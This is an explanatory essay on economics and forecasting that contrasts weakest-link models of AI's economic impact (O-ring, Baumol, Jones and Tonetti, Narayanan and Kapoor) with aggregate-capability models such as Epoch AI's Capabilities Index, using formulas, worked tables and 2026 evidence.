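# Weakest-link and aggregate-capability models of when AI transforms a domain

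## The question and the two kinds of forecast

Weakest-link models and aggregate-capability models are two ways of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform a field of work. In a weakest-link model, the least advanced necessary component limits the whole result and so determines when the transformation happens. That component may be a task AI cannot do, or something outside AI, such as a robot hand, a regulator's approval, or the way a company organises its staff. A forecaster using an aggregate-capability model extrapolates one overall measure of AI ability and predicts when effects will occur from the level that measure reaches. The choice of model matters a great deal. Published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

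By late 2026 there was evidence for both sides. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes it as one of dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI, or by people relying heavily on it. By the next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, had declared full confidence in the result, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

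Over the same period, American output per hour of work grew at an unremarkable pace, rising 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a faster annualized rate of 3.6% for the last quarter alone, but single-quarter figures are volatile. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity small so far and thought the recent pickup mostly predated generative AI. They did most of that analysis in June, before the autumn's proofs, but a footnote already lists the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the great open questions, among the signs that AI is speeding up research.

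AI could settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, yet the effect hardly showed in the national accounts. The two kinds of forecast differ on whether that gap is a short delay or a lasting feature of the technology.

### From invention to transformation

A domain is a field of work with a recognisable output, such as radiology, driving or mathematics. Transformation is a large, lasting change in a domain's output, cost or use of human labour. Adopting a tool does not by itself count. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from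 the year before.

Capability is what a system can do at all, given a fair chance. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at a task it is able to do. An AI that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten has the capability, but a law firm that cannot tell which drafts are flawed still has to pay someone to read them all. Reading the drafts is then the bottleneck, the component whose improvement would raise the result most, while improvements elsewhere would add little.

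Several steps separate a new capability from a transformed domain, and people who argue about "AI progress" often have different steps in mind. An invention is something new that someone can do or knows how to do. A product packages it for use. Adoption begins when people or firms start using the product, and diffusion is the whole spread of a technology into use, including the reorganisation of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path similarly and expect a different speed limit at each stage. They place the gap between models and applications in development, and they split diffusion into the time users need to learn and the organisational and legal changes that require many people to act together.

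An invention can stall before it becomes a product. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics, including a method for computing the Fourier transform (a basic operation in signal processing) in very slightly fewer steps than the standard one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results and did not expect anyone to deploy the new algorithm soon. But he was emphatic that complaints about usefulness missed the point, because some of the ideas would turn out to have practical value once people understood them (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

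A product can also stall after release. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure to support their slogan that "deployment is not diffusion". Executives similarly told Peck (2026), for *AI's anti-change agents*, that companies were spending billions of dollars to give workers access to AI tools, but that most had not worked out what to do next.

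Distinguishing these steps partly explains the productivity figures. Mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, and a proof is an invention, so AI could transform mathematics completely without changing national output per hour. But firms can also buy general-purpose models from the same developers for ordinary office work, and it is still puzzling that the effect of this use on national productivity is hard to find.

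### Who forecasts which way

The economist Charles Jones is the best-known proponent of the weakest-link view. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates it with the computer. Each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A machine inverts a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very fast, yet he expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses.

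Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar forecast with almost no math. They argue that most limits on AI's effects come from institutions, law and habit, so better models cannot remove them. In their experience, the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier software has already made the easy improvements there.

On the other side, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publish the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability fitted to scores on many benchmarks. They have also built growth models, such as *GATE* (2025), of how AI automation affects the economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and found it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In his 2024 essay *Machines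 of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumed a general level of ability that he called "powerful AI" and expected it to bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

Most of these people hold a mixture of the two views. Amodei's essay lists things that intelligence cannot speed up, such as slow experiments. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic of Jones writing as Bayesian Investor found much of his case sensible but still expected growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. They disagree mainly about how soon automation will arrive. Some economists have also built models in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one.

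Narayanan and Kapoor warned that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman level within a few years, may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That may be true of whole worldviews, but it seems too strong for the narrower question of dates, where a consistent middle position exists and can be written in one line of algebra.

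### One formula for both

Suppose a domain needs *n* tasks or other components, and that *x*₁ to *x*ₙ score how well AI, or the system around it, performs each. The generalized mean of those scores is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} + \dots + x_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula raises every score to the power *p*, takes the ordinary average, then raises the result to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, in which a high score anywhere makes up for a low one. As *p* falls, low scores weigh more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the minimum, where only the worst score counts, as *p* goes to minus infinity.

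An imaginary law office handles house sales. Each sale involves five tasks, and AI scores 0.9 on four of them (searching records, drafting, checking and correspondence) but 0.1 on the fifth, taking legal responsibility for the result. The table shows the office's overall score under each kind of mean, before and after two different improvements.

| Kind of mean | At the start | Four strong tasks rise to 1 | Weak task rises to 0.2 |
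|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Geometric (*p* → 0) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Minimum (*p* → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The same office counts as three-quarters automated or barely automated, depending on *p*. Perfecting the four strong tasks raises the average to 0.82 but does not change the minimum. A small gain on the weak task doubles the minimum, though it hardly changes the average.

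An aggregate-capability forecast sits near the top of the table. Epoch's index is the output of a statistical fit and not a plain average, but it shares the property that matters: good results on some tests offset poor ones on others. A weakest-link forecast sits near the bottom. Economists usually write the exponent in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another, with *p* = (σ − 1)/σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ below 1, which makes *p* negative. (They add up the tasks where the mean averages them. With a fixed number of equally important tasks, that changes the scale and nothing else.)

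The line is drawn at 1 because below it every task is essential, and no amount of success on other tasks makes up for a shortage in one. If the scores in the law office had no upper limit and the four strong ones grew without limit, the harmonic mean would level off at 0.5, while the geometric and arithmetic means would keep rising.

Two people can agree on *p* and still give very different dates, because the formula also depends on how uneven the scores are. If all five tasks scored 0.9, every row of the table would be 0.9. Someone who expects AI's weak areas to catch up as models improve can therefore accept that every task is essential and still trust a general index. AI Frontiers lists three disputes behind the spread in growth forecasts, including whether AI's odd mix of strengths and failures is temporary or a fundamental limit.

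*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, makes a respectable version of this optimistic case. Its substitution parameter plays the same role as *p*. In the paper's scenarios, full automation always multiplies world output a hundredfold. A more negative parameter delays more of the gains until the last tasks are automated, which removes the last bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu counted slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but still thought it unlikely to prevent that growth. Bottlenecks in these scenarios change when the growth comes, and a forecaster who believes that some task will never be automated has to argue for that separately.

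The choice of components matters as much as the exponent. A benchmark index has entries for coding and science questions but none for licensing law or hospital budgets. If the fifth task in the law office is missing from the list, only the four scores of 0.9 remain, and even a strict minimum gives 0.9. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divergence between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. Some of it may also come from the choice of components, with one side scoring the model and the other scoring the whole process of selling a house.

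The flexibility of both approaches can make them untestable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view, since they never predicted that capabilities would stall. Forecasters of explosive growth likewise made no promise about the productivity figures for 2026. Both replies are fair, but a weakest-link forecaster who names the bottleneck only afterwards can explain any delay, and an aggregate forecaster who never says which capability level should produce which effect can always say that the index has not risen far enough. To make their forecasts testable, the weakest-link forecaster has to name the bottleneck in advance, and the aggregate forecaster has to name the level at which an effect should appear.

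### Capability thresholds and outcome thresholds

Forecasts about AI safety predict two kinds of event. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. One example is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. An outcome threshold is the point when an effect occurs in the world, such as criminals running frequent attacks of that kind. Testers can establish in a week in a laboratory that a model has reached a capability threshold. Whether an outcome threshold is reached depends on who has the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

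The two kinds of forecast can differ. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares databases of known software flaws with databases of flaws that attackers have exploited, and the databases of exploited flaws are growing much more slowly. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the databases miss attacks that nobody noticed, and defenders may have patched many of the new flaws before attackers could use them. Still, a forecaster who assumed that attacks would grow as fast as discoveries would have guessed too high.

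Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link in a chain can be enough to do great damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack a bank, even if it is too mediocre at everything else to run one. But attackers also have necessary tasks to complete. Starting an epidemic requires materials, laboratory skill and a means of release, and a chatbot's advice doesn't supply the materials. How far outcomes lag behind AI capability therefore depends on whether the attacker's chain or the defender's is more fragile, which may differ between hacking and biology.

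Each kind of model may well be good at predicting a different kind of threshold. A general index might predict to within months when an AI system will pass a developer's test, but be years off on when attacks become common. A weakest-link model might predict the attacks better and be of little use for the test. The formula is consistent with either answer, so settling the question requires evidence of what AI systems did in trials and what happened once people used them.

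## Models in which the slowest task sets the pace

Economists built weak-link models long before anyone applied them to AI. Michael Kremer named his 1993 model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven. He supposed that making a product takes *n* tasks, gave each task a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and multiplied the qualities together:

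$$Y = B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

*B* is the value of the product when every task goes perfectly. Ten tasks at quality 0.99 keep 90% of that value, but ten at 0.9 keep only 35%. Nine perfect tasks and one at 0.1 keep 10%. No quality can exceed 1, so perfect work on the other tasks cannot make up for a botched one. In terms of the generalized mean, Kremer's product is the geometric mean of the task qualities raised to the power *n*, so a long process can lose much of its value even when average quality is high.

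Improving a task also adds more value when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task from 0.9 to 1 adds 9% of the full value if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 4% if they are at 0.9.

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) gives the O-ring effect as one reason promising inventions may fail to raise growth. American growth slumped after 1970, even though an economist in the late 1960s could have pointed to cheaper travel, better finance and the coming internet and predicted that growth in the leading economies would double.

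William Baumol's cost disease, an idea from the 1960s, concerns prices. Four musicians need as long to play a Schubert quartet today as they did in Schubert's time, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in industries where output per hour has soared. Concerts therefore become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, the slow activity takes a growing share of spending, and the whole economy's growth rate falls towards that of the slow activity.

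Suppose an economy spends half its income on each of two tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. If one task becomes ten times as productive and no workers switch tasks, total output rises by 82% and the improved task's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. A second tenfold improvement raises output by only another 9%. Output can never exceed twice its original level, however productive that task becomes.

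Computers seem to have followed this path. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti show that information technology's share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than firms found new uses for it.

### Infinite productivity with finite gains

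Jones and Tonetti's model of AI follows the same logic. Output *Y* depends on the outputs of many tasks:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

This is the generalized mean without the division by *n*, again with σ below 1. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. Machines can therefore replace people completely within a task, but extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another.

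The March 2026 draft sets σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti defend the choice with studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper bound on σ, because firms in the data could also automate more tasks when wages rose. This is a good argument for a σ below 1, but it leaves a wide range of possible values, and the results depend heavily on which one is used.

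Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while output from the rest, *U*, does not change. Let *F* be the output of the improving group, and let *a* and *b* be the weights of the two groups:

$$Y^{\,p} = aF^{\,p} + bU^{\,p}$$

Because *p* is negative, *F* to the power *p* shrinks to zero as *F* grows without limit. New output is then *b*^(1/*p*) times *U*. Nobody can observe the weight *b* directly, but in a competitive economy each group's share of total cost equals its term on the right divided by *Y* to the power *p*. If the improving tasks had a cost share *s* before the change, then 1 − *s* = *b*(*U*/*Y*)^*p*. Raising both sides to the power 1/*p* gives

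$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this, a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer. The table shows how much output rises if AI does all of that work with infinite productivity.

| σ | *p* | Exponent σ/(1 − σ) | Gain from software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from all cognitive work (*s* = 1/3) |
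|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 3 | 6.2% | 238% |

At σ = 0.9 the cognitive gain would be 38-fold, and at σ = 1 it would be infinite. In a May 2026 talk, Jones put the gain from infinite software at 2%, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, whereas the March draft used 0.3. The difference hardly matters for software, where the gain is small either way, but for cognitive work the choice of σ determines whether perfect AI adds the equivalent of a few good years of growth or transforms the economy.

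The formula also makes the pessimistic assumption that output from all other tasks stays fixed. People whose work AI took over would look for other jobs. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. But accountants who retrain as electricians may not be as good as existing electricians, so the gain in the first few years would probably be closer to 19%.

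Losses can be much larger than gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. For tasks worth 1% of GDP, a tenfold rise in productivity adds less than 1% to output, but a tenfold fall cuts output by 68% on impact. This loss is as sensitive to σ as the gains are: the production function gives 68% at σ = 0.2 and 39% at σ = 0.3. In Neely's milder, real example, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November 2026, and more than 1,000 flights ran late while crews used manual workarounds. The workarounds substituted for the failed system, and a model with a low σ allows very little substitution.

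### How automation feeds on itself

Jones and Tonetti also simulate AI arriving gradually through a feedback loop, rather than all at once. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas. The ideas make machines better at their tasks quickly and people better at theirs slowly, by 0.5% a year. Machines then become cheaper than people at more tasks, output rises, and more money goes into research. Ideas also get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, a given research budget adds only a quarter as much to it.

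They run the loop with two sets of numbers. The first continues the trends in American private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

| March 2026 draft, σ = 0.3 | Past patterns continue | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
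| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

With the computer industry's numbers, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. No economy will have infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being a useful description. The economy was not on this path in 2026, when American output per hour was rising about 2% a year.

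The last row of the table explains why the two futures differ so much. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of the feedback as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_L + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

where *g_L* is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks, *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g_Y* is the initial growth of total output, which they set at 3%. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. Above 1 it explodes. At 0.95 the constant rate is 19% a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still only 2.5% half a century from now.

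Private business is close to the dividing line. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.35 in the approximation, with everything else unchanged, gives a Φ of about 1.04. The estimate of *x* is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call the measurement "heroic". The model is therefore much better evidence that growth could be slow over the next few decades than it is about long-run growth.

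Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5% of tasks always require people, infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output by 20 to the power σ/(1 − σ), or about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. In this final stage of Baumol's disease, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

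They also simulate a case in which 3% of tasks stay human, one in which machines eventually take over every task, and one in between. If past patterns continue, growth is nearly the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. So even if the model is right, no one will be able to tell from growth statistics for decades whether a permanent bottleneck exists.

The model's estimates have changed from draft to draft. If past patterns continue, income in 2060 is higher than under steady growth by 19% in Jones's February slides, 13% in the March draft and 15% in his May slides. In the fast case, projected growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% in March to 13% in May. Bayesian Investor reported in July that σ had fallen to 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow the feedback, so other changes to the model must have outweighed it. The latest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026),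 came out through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November. The 68% loss that Neely quotes from it is also consistent with σ = 0.2.

The speed of automation can matter more than any of these revisions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ = 0.3, the formula for infinite productivity gives a one-time output gain of about 8% from perfecting half of that work. Most of the growth in the extreme scenario must therefore come from elsewhere, such as easier substitution, displaced workers finding new jobs, or faster innovation.

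Jones is thus an author of a paper from Anthropic's research institute that uses 15% growth as an illustration, not a forecast. He took leave from Stanford on 30 June to work for Anthropic, according to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article. The company had approached him after he finished that article.

### When the scarce task is no longer human

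Coey objects that the loop has a single stock of ideas improving machines for every task, following a fixed pattern of which tasks are easy. In practice, improving a bottleneck earns the most money, so inventors should focus on bottlenecks. But inventors have always had this incentive, and Jones and Tonetti fitted their pattern to 70 years of data in which people were already working on bottlenecks. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes inventors better at targeting bottlenecks than they used to be. Coey thinks it may, since AI could help scientists combine earlier work and search more efficiently, which would change parameters that the model holds constant.

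He also suggests adding digital workers as a third kind of input, beside people and ordinary machines. Firms could increase their number simply by investing, so the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer hold output back. But Jones and Tonetti's machines can already take over any task at which they become good enough, and investment already adds to their number. Digital workers would change the timing, because a general worker might replace people at thousands of tasks in the same year, while a drill or a spreadsheet replaces them at only a few. A digital worker would still need robotic hands for physical tasks such as rewiring a house.

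Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones most about robots. He expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and he attributes nearly all of the gap between his growth forecast and Jones's to that date. He thinks the main obstacle is now ordinary hardware engineering rather than learning software. He argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the scarce tasks.

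The first half of that argument agrees with the model. When machines can do every task, output in Jones and Tonetti's equations depends on capital alone, capital improves quickly, and growth explodes. The claim about σ goes too far, because a low σ means that whatever grows slowest holds back the rest, whether or not it is a person. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If the bottleneck shifts from people's skills, which grow by 0.5% a year, to power plants and transmission lines, which grow by 10%, the economy can expand much faster than before and still have a bottleneck. How much faster depends on how quickly the next scarce input can grow, which a forecaster has to argue separately for energy, minerals, land and permits.

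Other models produce rapid growth before every task is automated. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. If those tasks carry 30% of costs, making them infinitely productive raises output by about 73% at GATE's default substitution setting, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. At a σ of 0.3, the gain is only 17%. A one-off gain of 73% looks like explosive growth for a few years if it arrives quickly. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised to find effects this large so long before full automation. Growth above 30% a year in the model requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks.

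In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a growth explosion within six years if software research is fully automated along with only 5% of the work in other sectors. They add that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's main case likewise depends on automation staying near its historical pace, so these papers disagree less about weak links than their headline results suggest.

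### Why the order of the work matters

Models of the whole economy treat a job as a set of separate tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) return to Kremer's multiplicative model and add the realistic assumption that a worker who hands a task to a machine has more time for the others.

Suppose a worker has 12 hours for four tasks, each of which takes 4 hours to do perfectly, and the value of the work is the product of the four quality scores. Spending 3 hours on each task gives each a quality of 0.75, so the value is 0.32. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.7, slightly worse than the worker did, the worker has time to do the other three perfectly, and the value more than doubles, to 0.7. A forecaster who compared the human and the machine only on that task would have predicted that it would not be automated.

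The freed time also makes human work on the remaining tasks more valuable, so partial automation can raise a worker's pay. Because each decision to automate changes the return on the next, a firm may automate nothing for a long time and then automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), sudden changes of this kind result from the order of the steps. Production requires every step in fixed proportions, so σ is zero, which is a stricter assumption than Jones and Tonetti's. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a "chain", with a person checking only the final result.

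They give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose checking AI's work takes 20 minutes, a failed attempt means starting again, and AI's own time isn't counted. AI fetches data and drafts reports correctly 95% of the time, but gets the analysis right only 60% of the time. The data scientist can build the analysis by hand in 20 minutes, while checking AI's attempts until one is right would take 33 minutes on average, so the analysis looks better done by hand.

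If a human does the middle step, someone has to check the fetched data and the finished report separately, and the three steps take about 62 minutes. If AI does all three steps in a row, with one check at the end, they take about 37 minutes. The firm should therefore give AI the middle step, even though AI is worse at it, because this removes the separate check on the data.

With three equally hard steps in the same example, chaining them beats checking each one separately only when AI succeeds at each step more than about 58% of the time. Until AI reaches that level, improvements speed up the existing arrangement a little, but then the best arrangement changes abruptly and people stop checking two of the three outputs. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this explains the "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology shows little gain at first and a large one later. It also makes it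 hard to extrapolate the effects of AI from its early use, in either direction.

They looked for these patterns in records of tasks that people give to Anthropic's Claude, matched to lists of the steps in business processes and occupations. AI-run steps were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same number of AI-suitable steps, those where the suitable steps were scattered used AI for a smaller share of steps than those where they were clustered.

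This fits the theory, but it does not prove that chaining causes the clusters. Firms that use AI heavily may use it for everything they can, including adjacent steps. Another limitation is that a language model generated the order of tasks for the occupations, although the patterns also held in business processes that practitioners had put in order. Still, the results give a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do.

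### Rules and habits as the slowest component

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm can redesign its jobs in the long run, at some cost. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think such redesign, together with law and caution, will mostly determine how quickly AI transforms the economy. They expect the transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity.

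Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tightest limits on AI adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard this caution as a permanent feature of high-stakes work. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

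In terms of the generalized mean, Narayanan and Kapoor add components that AI research does not improve, such as a regulator's evidence, a hospital's liability rules, and a manager's willingness to reorganise a department. Their position is stronger than Jones and Tonetti's, whose model has any bottleneck disappear once machines get good enough. It is also much harder to check, because they give no elasticity or growth rate for any of these components.

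However, institutions respond to what a technology can do. Governments authorised Covid-19 vaccines within a year because many more people would have died if they had waited. A drug or legal service that was plainly better and cheaper would put similar pressure on the rules that kept it out, and new firms can start without the old departments that slow established ones. Coey's point that inventors gain more from removing a worse bottleneck also applies to lawmakers and founders. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the Covid vaccines still had to go through large trials, and that people who profit from a rule often fight to keep it. Their thesis is most convincing for licensed fields such as medicine and law, and least convincing for software, where a small company can deploy a new model the day it comes out.

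### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) bring together most of these bottlenecks in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities and say that standard theory permits explosive growth, which they demonstrate using an undergraduate growth model with innocuous-looking numbers. Even so, they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet money on a version of this view.

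They ask readers to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that grows 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in 30 years. Most people who find 15% growth plausible would probably hesitate if asked whether their country would be ten times richer by 2041.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to hold at once:

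1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and do not shift their money to messy jobs, personal services or scarce physical goods.
3. Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself advances explosively.

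The second condition is also known as Baumol's disease. The third is absent from Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where all output is sold and a fixed share of it is invested. The fourth involves the asymmetry that Neely describes, since an attack on one essential service could cause losses far greater than the value that service ever added.

If necessary conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply in the same way as Kremer's qualities. Five such conditions with a 70% chance each have a 17% chance of all holding. These five are not independent, though. If AI automated research and development, it would also speed up the design of robots and software for the rest of the economy, so the fifth condition makes the first much more likely. Multiplying separate guesses would therefore give too low a figure.

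A short burst of growth also probably doesn't need all five conditions. At GATE's σ, perfecting 30% of tasks over five years would raise output by more than 11% a year without any explosion in research. In the May version of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth was 13% by 2040, even with weak links built in and no task allowed to escape them. Moll and Imas call such rates extremely unlikely over a period that includes 2040. The disagreement is about Moll and Imas's first condition, whether machines in hospitals, building sites and schools can start improving as fast as computers did.

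## Models that extrapolate general capability

Jones and Tonetti ask how fast machines take over the economy's tasks, whereas aggregate-capability forecasters start from a single number for AI's general ability. The two in wide use are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which the non-profit METR devised to measure the length of tasks AI can finish.

### How 41 benchmarks become one score

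Single benchmarks are poor guides to long-run progress, because models reach the top of each one within a few years. Epoch AI therefore joins 41 of them into one scale, using models with scores on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is compared with the others. Each model *m* has an ability *C_m*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*. The expected score is

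$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model ten points better scores 73% if the slope is 0.1, and 95% if it is 0.3. Scores on steep benchmarks therefore rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability, as Epoch AI points out, while shallow benchmarks can distinguish between models over a wider range. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of scores.

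The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave it 169 and reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A line rising 14 points a year from the September 2024 models would have reached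 only about 167 by then.

Old scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data or changes its method, which may explain the two figures for GPT-6 Astra. In one such change, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ran from 159 to 166, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

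### One ability or many

A single score for general capability is useful only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was only slightly higher (0.79) between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, than between benchmarks of different types (0.68).

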